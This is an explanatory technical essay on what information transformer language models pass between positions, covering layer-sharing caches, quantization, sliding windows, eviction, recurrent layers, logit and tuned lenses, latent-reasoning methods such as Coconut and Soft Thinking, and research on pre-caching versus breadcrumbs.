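DeepSeek's next model, the subject of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), changes which layers' results later positions can read at all. It has 40 layers, and most of them have no long-range keys and values of their own. In the lower half, one layer in each group of six makes them and the other five reuse them. All 20 layers in the upper half share a single set, which the model makes from the state after layer 20. For tokens outside the window of 128, this leaves four readable states:

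| Layer at the later position | State behind the long-range keys and values |
| --- | --- |
| 1–2 | None |
| 3–8 | h(s,2), two tokens per entry |
| 9–14 | h(s,8), two tokens per entry |
| 15–20 | h(s,14), two tokens per entry |
| 21–40 | h(s,20), one token per entry |

In an ordinary 40-layer transformer, layer 40 could read h(s,39). Here it gets only h(s,20) from a distant token, so it cannot directly read what layers 21 to 39 computed there. For most of a prompt, those results are never computed, because the software runs only the lower 20 layers over the whole prompt and then runs the upper 20 over the last 128 tokens. Generated tokens go through all 40 layers, but later tokens can directly read the upper half's results only within the window.

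This also weakens the reply that different blocks can pass on different parts of the state. Each entry has 512 numbers. Three sets have one entry for every two tokens, and one set has an entry for every token, for a total of 1,280 numbers per token. That is a quarter of the residual width of 5,120, so even combined, the long-range entries can't hold a complete residual vector for each token.

For each new token, the lower half makes three selections of 512 entries, and the upper half makes five. Counting two tokens per entry in the lower half and one in the upper half, a new token can directly read at most 5,632 earlier positions outside the window, in a context of up to a million. The upper half's first selection also produces a pool of up to 16,384 candidates, and its later selections can pick only from this pool.

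Despite this reduced access, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports better overall performance than V4-Flash, with about a quarter of the long-range cache. The new model's larger main network (552 billion parameters, up from 284 billion) and improved training data may have made up for the lost access, but the result shows that a strong model can work with very narrow access. DeepSeek warns that selection errors may still cause failures in cases it hasn't tested.

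### Rounding

Quantization stores each number with fewer bits, so values that differ by less than the rounding step can become identical. V4.1-Flash uses 4 bits for each number in its long-range entries. Those bits encode a sign and a size of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, which is multiplied by a scale shared across a group of 16 numbers. With a scale of 1, both 1.8 and 2.3 become 2.

Rounding loses fine differences across the whole cache rather than removing particular tokens or layers. How much rounding a model tolerates depends on what it stores. DeepSeek found that the entries for the 128-token window were sensitive to rounding and kept them at 8 bits, while the long-range entries worked at 4 bits after training that simulated the rounding. Singh describes the KVQuant method, which isolates unusually large numbers and rounds the rest to 3 bits with almost no loss in prediction quality.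 At 2 bits, the loss was modest and depended on the task.

### Sliding windows and relay

In a layer with a sliding window, a position can read only the last w positions, including itself, so the software can delete that layer's older keys and values. In Gemma 3-4B, 29 of the 34 layers work this way, and the other five can read the whole text.

Information from outside the window can still arrive if positions in between pass it on. With a window of four positions, for example, information from position 1 can reach position 10 in three blocks:

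```
Block 1:  position 4 reads position 1
Block 2:  position 7 reads position 4
Block 3:  position 10 reads position 7
```

Each block extends the reach by w−1 positions, so after T blocks, a position can depend on tokens up to T(w−1) places back. *LT2* (2026) proves this by induction for a single layer applied repeatedly, and the same argument works for a stack of different layers. For one block, the claim follows from the definition of the window. For T blocks, the oldest position in the window is w−1 places back. If the claim holds for T−1 blocks, that position can already depend on tokens up to (T−1)(w−1) places before it, which gives a total reach of T(w−1).

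For 40 layers and a window of 128, the limit would be 5,080 positions. In V4.1-Flash, relay is also the only way for the upper half's results to get beyond the window without first becoming text. Only the 19 layers above layer 21 can relay its results, so they can travel at most 2,413 positions.

We can infer little from these limits about how much information reaches a later position through intermediate ones. Each intermediate position has to give the information enough attention weight and keep it in its residual stream along with everything else, before the final reader's query exists. If nothing at position 4 makes the model pick up a name from position 1, position 10 cannot get the name from position 4, whatever its query.

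Actual reach falls well short of the limit. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* cites measurements and theoretical arguments that reach grows more slowly than the number of layers and favours recent tokens. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) explains that information is harder for a model to learn to use when it takes several hops.

To rebuild the window entries in the upper half of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* exactly, the software would have to run 2,560 prompt tokens through that half's 20 layers, because each layer depends on another 128 positions of the layer below. Instead, it runs only the last 128 tokens, which cuts off everything the windows would have relayed from earlier tokens, and the effect on response quality was negligible. This suggests that long relays through the windows contributed little in this model. It is weaker evidence for models like Gemma, because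 V4.1-Flash can fetch distant information through its long-range entries, and DeepSeek also trained it with the same shortcut.

### Eviction

Eviction deletes the keys and values of selected tokens to free memory. Whoever runs the model usually decides whether to use it, so the same model can have different access to its past on different servers. Singh compares several rules for choosing which tokens to keep. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones, H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, and SnapKV selects tokens based on the attention at the end of the prompt.

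Once the software has deleted an entry, no later query can read it. Some information about the token can remain if a position still in the cache read the entry earlier, as with windows. Methods such as Quest avoid this loss by keeping the whole cache and choosing part of it for each query, which saves time but not memory.

Deleting tokens that carry no useful content can be surprisingly harmful. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) explains that performance collapses when the window moves past the first few tokens, because many heads use them as attention sinks. If a sink has a weight of 0.9, the remaining positions share 0.1. Without the sink, their weights have to add up to 1, so each becomes ten times as large and the head adds a strong signal where it used to add almost nothing. StreamingLLM prevents this by keeping the sinks.

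The measured effect of eviction depends heavily on the measure used. According to Singh, SnapKV nearly matches the full cache's accuracy on collections of long-text tasks while keeping about 25 percent of the tokens. Qasim and colleagues tested five eviction methods, including SnapKV, on two small Qwen models with a context of 512 tokens. Even when the methods kept 75 percent of the tokens, only 6 to 28 percent of the output matched the original. Exact matching is a much stricter test than task accuracy, since a model can give the same answer in different words. But the probabilities also changed a lot, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap. Tasks that depend on one arbitrary detail in the text are the most vulnerable to eviction. Singh notes that their accuracy can drop suddenly when a method evicts too much.

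### Layers with a fixed-size state

Recurrent layers don't keep separate entries for each position at all. In the simplest version, known as linear attention, a layer has one matrix S and adds every new token to it:

```
S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t · k_tᵀ
o_t = S_t · q_t
```

The vectors k, v and q are columns, so the product of a value and a transposed key is a matrix. Suppose the keys have two entries, and the first three tokens have the keys (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6, 0.8). In linear attention, a query of (1,0) should retrieve the first value, but it returns the first value plus 0.6 times the third. Only two keys with two entries can be perpendicular, so a third must overlap with at least one of the others. Ordinary attention can suppress the third token by scaling up the scores, because the exponential then increases the ratio of the first token's weight to the third's. Linear attention has no exponential,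 so a longer query scales both parts equally.

With keys and values of 128 entries, the matrix has 16,384 numbers per head, however long the text is. As the text grows, individual tokens become harder to separate, and no later query can restore them. More advanced versions let old content fade or overwrite it, which keeps recent tokens clearer but permanently removes older ones.

It is also hard to remove one token from such a state afterwards. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) tests models that combine ordinary attention with recurrent layers (Lightning, Mamba-2 and GDN). The researchers could limit ordinary attention to recent tokens by hiding older positions, but this doesn't work for recurrent layers. To limit those to roughly the last 2,048 tokens, they split the text into overlapping pieces of 3,072 tokens and restarted the state from zero in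 each.

In theory, a recurrent state can carry information over any distance, because every token affects it. But *Block-Recurrent Transformers* points out that the LSTM, an older recurrent network, has difficulty carrying information over more than a few hundred tokens. The paper also reports that in some cases its own model, which combines a recurrent state with sliding windows, correctly predicted information from more than 60,000 tokens back.

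## What later positions cannot read: final-layer states and tokens not chosen

Later positions cannot read the final-layer state h(s,L), because no further block makes keys and values from it. The last block's output reaches the next position only through the token that the software picks. Narrow values, compression and rounding reduce what later positions get from the earlier-layer states they can read.

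The essay *information flow in transformers* compares the model to a program that runs one instruction per block. Each instruction first writes to that block's memory and then reads from it. Anything the program computes after its last write can be passed on only through its return value, a single token. Choosing one token out of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while a final-layer state h(s,L) with 8,192 entries occupies 131,072 bits at two bytes per entry.

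### A draw between two words

Suppose a four-block model has read "The shop closes on", with one token per word. It gives "Sunday" a probability of 0.55 and "Monday" 0.40, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.05. To sample, the software can divide the range from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability, and then draw a random number. If "Sunday" comes first and "Monday" second, a draw of 0.71 falls in the stretch for "Monday", which runs from 0.55 to 0.95, so "Monday" becomes the token at position 5.

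| At position 4 | What position 5 receives |
| --- | --- |
| h(4,0) to h(4,3) | A projection of each, through the keys and values of blocks 1 to 4 |
| Results of block 4, and so h(4,4) | Nothing |
| Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40 | Nothing |
| Random number 0.71 | Nothing |
| Sampling settings, such as the temperature | Nothing |
| The choice of "Monday" | The embedding of "Monday", as h(5,0) |

A researcher could confirm this by changing h(4,4) so that "Monday" had a probability of 0.94 and "Sunday" 0.03. If the software again picked "Monday", every later vector would be the same as before. They would also be the same if a user had typed "Monday" into a prepared reply.

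In an ordinary run, the probabilities depend only on the text so far, so the model could recompute them at a later position. But the exact values require block 4's weights, and block 4's output at a later position goes into that position's own final-layer state. The model could use the recomputed probabilities to choose its next word, and write that it had expected "Sunday". It couldn't process them further without writing something down, unless its lower blocks had learned to make a similar prediction.

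Later positions cannot recover the random number, because it came from outside the model. Someone who knew the probabilities and the order of the stretches could infer from "Monday" only that the number was between 0.55 and 0.95. The sampling settings are also outside the model, and the cache contains no record of them. For example, at a temperature of 0.5, the software doubles all logits before the softmax, which turns 0.55 and 0.40 into about 0.65 and 0.35.

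### Predictions form before the last block

The probabilities don't appear from nowhere in the last block. Each block adds to the same vector, so earlier states may already lean towards the likely tokens, and later positions can read those states. The logit lens makes this visible by leaving out the updates of all remaining blocks:

```
Model's output:  W_U · norm( h(s,l) + updates of blocks l+1 to L )
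Logit lens:      W_U · norm( h(s,l) )
```

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and applied it to a 48-layer GPT-2 model. The intermediate guesses often got close to the final distribution long before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an", for example, they included "enormous" and "massive", which are wrong but sensible. By the middle layers, the model had usually narrowed down the candidates, although their order could still be wrong and their probabilities inexact. But sometimes the answer appeared only in the very last layers, as with the second "plasma" in a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma".

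The logit lens assumes that intermediate states represent tokens in the same way as the final state. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed that this assumption often fails. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. Its average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the average outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

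The tuned lens first translates each state with a matrix and an added vector, trained separately for each layer to match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. This reduced the bias and gave much better predictions. The directions with the most influence on the lens also tended to have a large influence on the model's output. A later position needs a similar translation. Value matrices can provide one, since they are also trained separately for each block, but they are trained to produce useful values, not to copy the prediction.

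*Darkness Visible* (2026) includes a layer-by-layer comparison of the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. The figures are the share of positions where the top guess was the correct next token:

| State | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h(s,1) | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| h(s,6) | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| h(s,9) | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| h(s,11), the last readable state | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| h(s,12), the final-layer state | 39.0% | 39.0% |

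The last readable state was almost as good at predicting the next word as the final one, but individual cases varied a lot. After "Abraham", the model favoured "Lincoln" from the first block. In another text, "moon" overtook "planet" in the feed-forward step of block 11, the last step whose results later positions can read. In a sentence about the speed of light, "second" came first only in block 12, too late for later positions to read. For 3 percent of all tokens, the tuned lens ranked the correct token first only in the last block.

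The states can also contain a better answer than the output. The correct token ranked first in at least one layer at 47 percent of positions and in the final layer at 39 percent, so at about 8 percent it ranked first in an earlier layer but not in the final one. Many of these cases may be coincidence, because early layers tend to predict common words.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) measured how strong this tendency is in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* by applying the tuned lens to four models as they predicted the next word in Wikipedia passages. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80 percent of the early top guesses. They also trained another lens that learned from the most common token 1,000 times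 less often, and that token still dominated the early guesses, so the pattern wasn't just an artefact of training the lens on common words.

The layer at which the final choice first became the top prediction depended on the word. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, this happened around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For single-token answers to factual questions, it happened around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama. For answers with several tokens, the first token became the top prediction around layer 25 in both models. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so a later position that reads a prediction from layer 20 has about 11 complete blocks left to use it, and one that reads a prediction from layer 25 has about six.

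On multiple-choice questions, the readable states often contained the candidate answers before the decision. Around the middle of the model, all the permitted answers had risen to the top of the ranking, but their order kept changing in the upper half. Gupta and colleagues checked this without the lens by copying states from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into a question with the answers A to D. Pythia still answered with a letter if the copied state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if it came from a late one.

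Audio models show a similar pattern. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports how often a layer's top three predictions included the model's final choice. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate reached 40 percent in the middle layers and rose steadily from layer 21 towards 100 percent. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero before layer 19 and rose sharply at layer 21.

### Comparing what was expected with what came

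In the shop example, position 5 starts with the embedding of "Monday". If "Sunday" was already ahead in h(4,2), block 3 at position 5 can read that from position 4 and add it to a residual stream that also contains "Monday". The feed-forward step of block 3 can then respond to the mismatch between the two words. This lets the model represent roughly that a different word had been more likely, but does not give it the figures 0.55 and 0.40.

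One reason is that the last block can still change them considerably. The two probabilities correspond to a difference of about 0.32 between the logits of "Sunday" and "Monday". If the last block shifted this difference by 0.64 toward the less likely word, that word would become the more likely one, and even a perfect reading of h(4,3) at a later position would give the wrong order.

The discrepancy was much larger in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment with injected concepts. A few layers before the end, the logit lens showed a probability of "yes" close to 100 percent, but the output probability was 39.9 percent, even when the prompt explained how the cache passes on information. A later position could therefore read a strong "yes" where the model's output favored "no". Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also weakened the signal in their final layers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*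 (2026) uses the lens to find where a model counting characters suppresses the correct answer.

Like a probe, the lens can detect information that no later position reads. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information the model uses may also never appear as a top-ranked token.

### Traces of the runner-up

A model's top prediction can be fixed as "Sunday" in the middle layers before "Monday" is fixed as its second. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) ran GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, on 60,000 tokens of news text and recorded the layer after which the token in each place of the logit-lens ranking no longer changed. On average, the first place became fixed earliest, followed by the second, and so on down to the fifth.

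A simple classifier could tell from a single state how many places were settled, with 91.4 percent accuracy where chance was 20 percent. Moving a state from a position where the first place had just settled into another position with the same top token could make the first place there settle at that layer too. When the model's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right much more often if that second choice had settled before the last layer.

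The cache can carry useful information about a word that the software did not pick, but this information is less reliable than for the top-ranked word. Lower places in the ranking settle at later layers, and for many tokens they do not settle before the last layer. Lioubashevski and colleagues stopped at the fifth place because, in at least one of their models, places beyond it settled in time for fewer than 5 percent of tokens. They also excluded tokens whose first place settled in the last 15 percent of layers.

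This order is not evidence that the model deliberately considers one alternative after another, because a GPT2-XL with random weights, which has learned nothing, also settled the first four places in order. Scores at the top of a ranking tend to be further apart, so small updates are less likely to change the first place than the fourth, which may explain part of the effect.

### Alternatives that existed only outside the network

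"Sunday" left traces in the shop example because the model computed it as a candidate at position 4, and position 4 is still in the cache. The model never processed "Sunday" as an input, so there is no column of keys and values for it. Some ways of generating text do run the model on words that don't end up in the final text, but those words leave even less behind.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one parallel pass. Suppose the draft is "Sunday at noon", and after the check the software replaces "Sunday" with "Monday". By then, the large model has computed keys and values for "Sunday", "at" and "noon" in every block. The software deletes or overwrites these entries and continues from "Monday", so no later position can read what the model computed at the rejected tokens. The state at "on", the token before the draft,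 remains and is the same as it would be without a draft.

Beam search keeps several continuations of a text and drops the lowest-scoring ones as it goes. If one beam continues "The shop closes on" with "Sunday" and another with "Monday", they share the cache entries for those four words but have separate entries from position 5 on. Positions in the "Monday" beam never attend to the "Sunday" beam's separate entries, even while both beams exist. When the software drops the "Sunday" beam, it can free those entries without affecting the "Monday" beam.

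The same applies when a service generates several answers to one prompt and shows the user the best. While generating each answer, the model can read the prompt and that answer's earlier tokens. If the user continues the conversation, the model has no access to the other answers unless the service adds their text to the conversation, in which case the model processes it like any other input.

A model can therefore have partial access to a word it nearly chose, but it has no access to a paragraph it wrote in a discarded answer, because the cache has no record of that paragraph or of any score it received.

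### Feeding back the final-layer state

The Feedback Transformer of Fan and colleagues removes the limit, because h(s,L) is part of the memory that all its layers read. In their tests on a small character-level dataset, a memory with only the top layer's states did almost as well as the sum of all layers. When every layer could read only the first layer's output, the model did no better than an ordinary transformer. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a feedback model with 126 million parameters reached a perplexity of 18.3 (lower is better), compared with 19.9 for an ordinary transformer with 140 million.

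Training is slower if block 1 at each position needs the final-layer state of the position before it. An ordinary model with 80 blocks can process a training text of 2,000 tokens in 80 successive steps, one per block, with all positions in parallel. With this dependency, each position must wait for the previous one to pass through all 80 blocks, so the same text takes 160,000 steps. Fan and colleagues took 3.5 days to train such a model on WikiText-103, compared with 1.2 days for the ordinary model. Generation is sequential in both models, and theirs was faster, at 2,176 words per second compared with 592, mainly because all its layers share one set of keys and values. It would still have to process a long prompt one token at a time, while an ordinary model can process the prompt's tokens in parallel.

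The top layer may not be the best one to feed back. *TransformerFAM* (2024) connects intermediate layers instead, on the grounds that the top three layers mostly prepare the output and represent information very differently from the rest. The recurrent design by Oncescu and colleagues also makes h(s,L) readable, but only in block L, with just one feed-forward step left to process it.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, proposed a method called Coconut that needs no new connections. During its reasoning, the model doesn't choose a token. It takes the normalised final-layer state and uses it in place of the next embedding:

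```
Ordinary decoding:  h(s+1,0) = embedding of the chosen token
Coconut:            h(s+1,0) = norm( h(s,L) )
```

The next position now starts with the complete final-layer state, except for the vector's length, and later positions can read a projection of it from block 1 on. Because the model doesn't sample a token here, the vector can favour both "Sunday" and "Monday". After a fixed number of these continuous thoughts, the model returns to ordinary tokens for its answer.

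To train this, Hao and colleagues started with GPT-2 and examples of written reasoning, and then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts, one stage at a time. They tested it on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and on ProsQA, their own logic puzzles, in which the model has to find a path through a network of statements:

| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
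| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Pause tokens, trained in the same stages | 24.1% | 96.6% |

Coconut's high score on ProsQA is weak evidence that feeding back the final state helps, because pause tokens (last row) did almost equally well. A pause token is a fixed symbol that gives the model an extra position to compute in but carries nothing from h(s,L), so most of the gain probably came from the training stages and not from the feedback. GSM8k provides better evidence for the feedback, since Coconut scored 10 points higher than pause tokens, although it still scored well below written reasoning.

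Hao and colleagues also examined whether a continuous thought can represent several possible next steps at once. They stopped the continuous reasoning partway through a ProsQA puzzle and made the model continue in words. After one thought, the model gave its top-ranked first step a probability of only 0.33. After two, it gave a probability of 0.87 to a step that followed from a different first step. Sampling a step after the first thought could therefore have committed the model to the wrong branch.

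Coconut takes less compute to train than a full feedback model because only the continuous thoughts have to be computed sequentially. With n thoughts, each training example takes n+1 passes. Hao and colleagues still describe these sequential passes as an obstacle to parallel training. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces Coconut and CODI on newer models with up to 4 billion parameters. CODI trains continuous thoughts to match the internal states of a model that reasons in words.

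### Feeding back a mixture of tokens

Larger models pose a further problem for Coconut. According to *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), models with fewer than 7 billion parameters typically use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a final-layer state resembles an embedding. Larger models usually have separate matrices, so a final-layer state is an unfamiliar input, and even extensive retraining may not fix that.

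Their method keeps the probabilities and discards the state. The next input is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by probability. In practice, the software first removes unlikely tokens and rescales the rest. If only the two days remain, the shop example gives

```
h(5,0) = 0.58 · embedding("Sunday") + 0.42 · embedding("Monday")
```

Position 5 now receives the probabilities that ordinary sampling would have lost, although they are mixed into one vector. The method is used only during reasoning, and the answer consists of ordinary tokens. It requires no training, so losing parallel training isn't a problem. But the model wasn't trained on such mixtures, and long stretches of them can make its output repetitive. Zhang and colleagues therefore end the reasoning when the model's confidence has been very high for several steps in a row.

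They reported that QwQ-32B averaged 86.3 percent accuracy on four maths and science tests, up from 83.8 percent with ordinary sampling, while using 11.6 percent fewer tokens. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, used the same software on eight tests and found that average accuracy fell, from 82.4 to 80.1 percent for QwQ-32B and from 78.5 to 72.1 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Part of the disagreement may be chance. On AIME 2024, the two papers' results for Soft Thinking with QwQ-32B differ by only two of the 30 problems. The gap on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is harder to attribute to chance, since the first paper reported 67.2 percent and the second 59.6 percent.

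Wu and colleagues found that, across nearly a million reasoning steps, the model's prediction after a mixture was usually almost identical to its prediction after the most likely token alone, and had little in common with its prediction after the second most likely token. They also mixed pairs of tokens with different meanings, using weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and tracked both with the logit lens. Continuations of both tokens became more probable in the first two or three layers, but after that the first token's continuations dominated and the second's faded. The model therefore received the alternative token but made little use of it, and because it consistently followed the most likely token, its text was close to what greedy decoding produces.

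This applies to models that have not been trained on mixtures. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason with mixtures, and reports better results than the same kind of training with ordinary tokens. SoftCoT trains a small projection that turns the states of a separate assistant model into inputs for the main model. These inputs carry nothing from the main model's final-layer state, so later positions still cannot read that state. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) compares its method with Coconut, SoftCoT and Soft Thinking as baselines.

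Wu and colleagues' remedy was to restore randomness by adding a random number to the logarithm of each probability before forming the mixture. This improved results over both plain Soft Thinking and ordinary sampling. *SofT-GRPO* also relies on this kind of noise. The next position's input then depends on both the random draw and the probabilities, but the model can't separate the two at that position. If the noise for "Monday" is 1 higher than for "Sunday", the weights in the example become about 0.34 for "Sunday" and 0.66 for "Monday". A model that gave the two words those probabilities from the start, with equal noise on both, would produce exactly the same input.

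## What models store at earlier positions and use later

Although training scores a language model only on predicting the next token, the state at each position can also hold information that helps predict later tokens. The score at a later position depends on the keys and values read from earlier positions, so training also adjusts the computation that produces them.

In the text "Anna lost her keys", with one token per word, knowing that Anna is usually a woman's name hardly helps the model predict "lost" at position 1, but it helps a lot at position 2, where the next token is "her". If a small change to the weights made position 1 store this information more clearly, the loss at position 2 (the penalty for giving "her" a low probability) would fall. The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, includes this effect, so training shifts the weights in that direction.

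Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, made this explicit by pretending that every position i has its own copy of the weights, θ_i. With ℓ_j as the loss at position j, the gradient is

```
Σ_i  Σ_{j ≥ i}  ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i
```

Terms with j = i improve position i's own prediction, while terms with j > i change what position i computes to help later positions. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms with j = i and 2,016 with j > i, though many of those 2,016 may be tiny. The last block's feed-forward step has no terms with j > i, because later positions can't read its result.

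Wu, Morris and Levine proposed two explanations for why earlier states contain information that later positions use. In pre-caching, the model computes something at a position because it will help later, even if it is irrelevant to the prediction there. This can make the current prediction worse, since the position has limited room and few blocks to work with. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that are most useful for the current prediction are also useful later, so the model provides them to later positions without extra computation. A feature here is a piece of information that the model encodes along one direction of the residual stream. For example, storing at position 1 that Anna is a woman only to help predict "her" later would be pre-caching, while storing that Anna is a person would be a breadcrumb, because it helps to predict a verb like "lost" next and a pronoun later.

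### Training without the later gradients

To tell the two apart, Wu, Morris and Levine trained models with the j > i terms removed, a method they called myopic training. A position can still read earlier states, but its loss can no longer change how the model computes them. Any benefit a myopic model gets from earlier states must therefore come from breadcrumbs.

They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch that is on with probability p. The model has to output x_n if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers if it is on. A two-layer model can solve this by computing sin(10x_n) at every position in the first layer, before it is needed, and adding ten of these results in the second. Without stored results, it would have to compute ten sines in a single layer.

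The ordinary model stored the sines. A linear probe could recover sin(10x_n) from the state after the first layer, but it could recover the sines of earlier numbers only after the second layer. The model learned to compute each sine even though, with p = 0.01, there is a 90 percent chance that no later position will use it. Its loss, scaled by p, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

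On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading the states of a frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so breadcrumbs alone provide about 94 percent of the benefit. The model in the third row is given an ordinary model's past and can use all of its own computation to predict its next token, yet its loss is only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Pre-caching therefore seems to make the ordinary GPT-2 only slightly worse at predicting the next token.

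In the same comparison on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. These runs started from models that had already been trained normally, so part of the gap may come from the difficulty of unlearning. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, which left little room to prepare for much later tokens. Pre-caching could therefore matter considerably more in current models than the GPT-2 result suggests.

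### Three ways to learn a feature

Pre-caching is one way for a position to acquire a feature that its own prediction doesn't need. Another is what Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns for one position tends to happen at others too. If the model needs to compute at position 50 whether a name belongs to a woman, it may also compute this at position 1, even if no later token reads the result there.

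They split the gradient according to how it relates to one state, h(i,k). Let L_j be the loss at position j, and let L_j* be the same loss with h(i,k) treated as a constant, so that no gradient passes through it. Then

```
direct learning:  ∇L_i − ∇L_i*
pre-caching:      Σ_{j > i} ( ∇L_j − ∇L_j* )
circuit sharing:  Σ_j ∇L_j*
```

Losses before position i don't depend on h(i,k), so for them ∇L_j equals ∇L_j*. When we add the three lines, the other starred terms cancel and the sum is the full gradient, so these are the only three ways training can produce a feature in h(i,k).

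Rofin and colleagues used two methods to separate mechanisms such as pre-caching and circuit sharing. In one, they trained models with a mechanism missing. Myopic training removes pre-caching. To limit circuit sharing, they used one set of weights up to a certain position and another set after it, while later positions could still read the keys and values from earlier ones.

They tried this on two tasks in which ten random tokens come first and the answers follow. In Majority, the answer is the most frequent token so far. In Conditioned Majority, it is the token that most often came right after an "A". The second task takes two attention layers, one to mark the tokens that follow an "A" and one to find the marked tokens. The marks are useless during the random part, because nothing helps to predict a random token. Accuracy on the first answer was as follows:

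| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 100% | 99% |
| Separate weights for the two parts | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic | 100% | 76% |
| Myopic with separate weights | 96% | 76% |

Only removing pre-caching made the second task unlearnable. Separate weights did no harm there, because gradients from the later loss could still reach the earlier part through attention. In both tasks, probes for the relevant feature during the random part performed worst when both mechanisms were missing.

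The other method attributes a feature to its sources in an ordinary training run. Rofin and colleagues trained a model to the end and fitted a probe to find the feature's direction. Then they repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same order of data. At each step, they split the update into its three parts and measured how far each part moved the feature towards its value in the finished model. Summing each part's movements over the run gives the influence of the corresponding mechanism.

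They applied it to a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier research had found that such models represent the board, but unreliably. At any moment, some occupied squares affect which moves are legal next and others don't, so only the former help with the next prediction. The 95 percent intervals for the influence of each mechanism were:

| Mechanism | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
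| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't matter yet, direct learning has no clear effect, and the model learns them through pre-caching and circuit sharing. This explains why probes could recover these squares, but less well than the others. Circuit sharing appears to contribute more. Much of what a position stores for later may therefore be there because the model needed it elsewhere. The figures come from a single training run, and Rofin and colleagues describe the results for individual squares and positions as noisy.

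Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer models on simple children's stories. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29 and the ordinary ones 2.53, a gap of 0.76, compared with 0.12 in the GPT-2 experiment. The models and texts differed, and the gradient may also have been blocked at a different point. Wu, Morris and Levine blocked it before the key and value matrices, so those matrices could still learn to serve later positions. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after them, which would prevent that learning too and could explain part of the larger gap.

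Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so these features didn't depend on pre-caching. Pre-caching did matter for a feature tracking how far into the original story a token was, which the model had to infer from a random 64-token excerpt. In the middle two layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than direct learning did.

Repeating the training run of a large model would cost too much, so they used an approximation for Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at one token and divided the total change in later predictions by the change in the next-token prediction. Across 14,565 features, this ratio ranged from 0.002 to 13,711. A feature for the article "An" scored 0.011. The highest-scoring feature, for class and method definitions in code, mostly affects predictions beyond the next token. Features related to code or the structure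 of text were more common at both extremes. A very high ratio may only mean that the immediate effect was close to zero. The method also describes the finished model, not how training produced it.

Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, and features with a high ratio contributed less to it than features with a low one. They take this as strong evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation, in which a state predicts later words because similar features are useful at neighbouring positions. The result is weaker evidence against preparation in general, because a feature that tracks an open code block, for example, can be important later without indicating any particular word.

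### Facts about a subject

To complete "The Colosseum stands in the city of", a model could look up the city at the last word or already have it stored at "Colosseum". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) found evidence that the lower blocks first add many related attributes to the state at the subject, and attention at a later position then extracts the one needed to complete the sentence.

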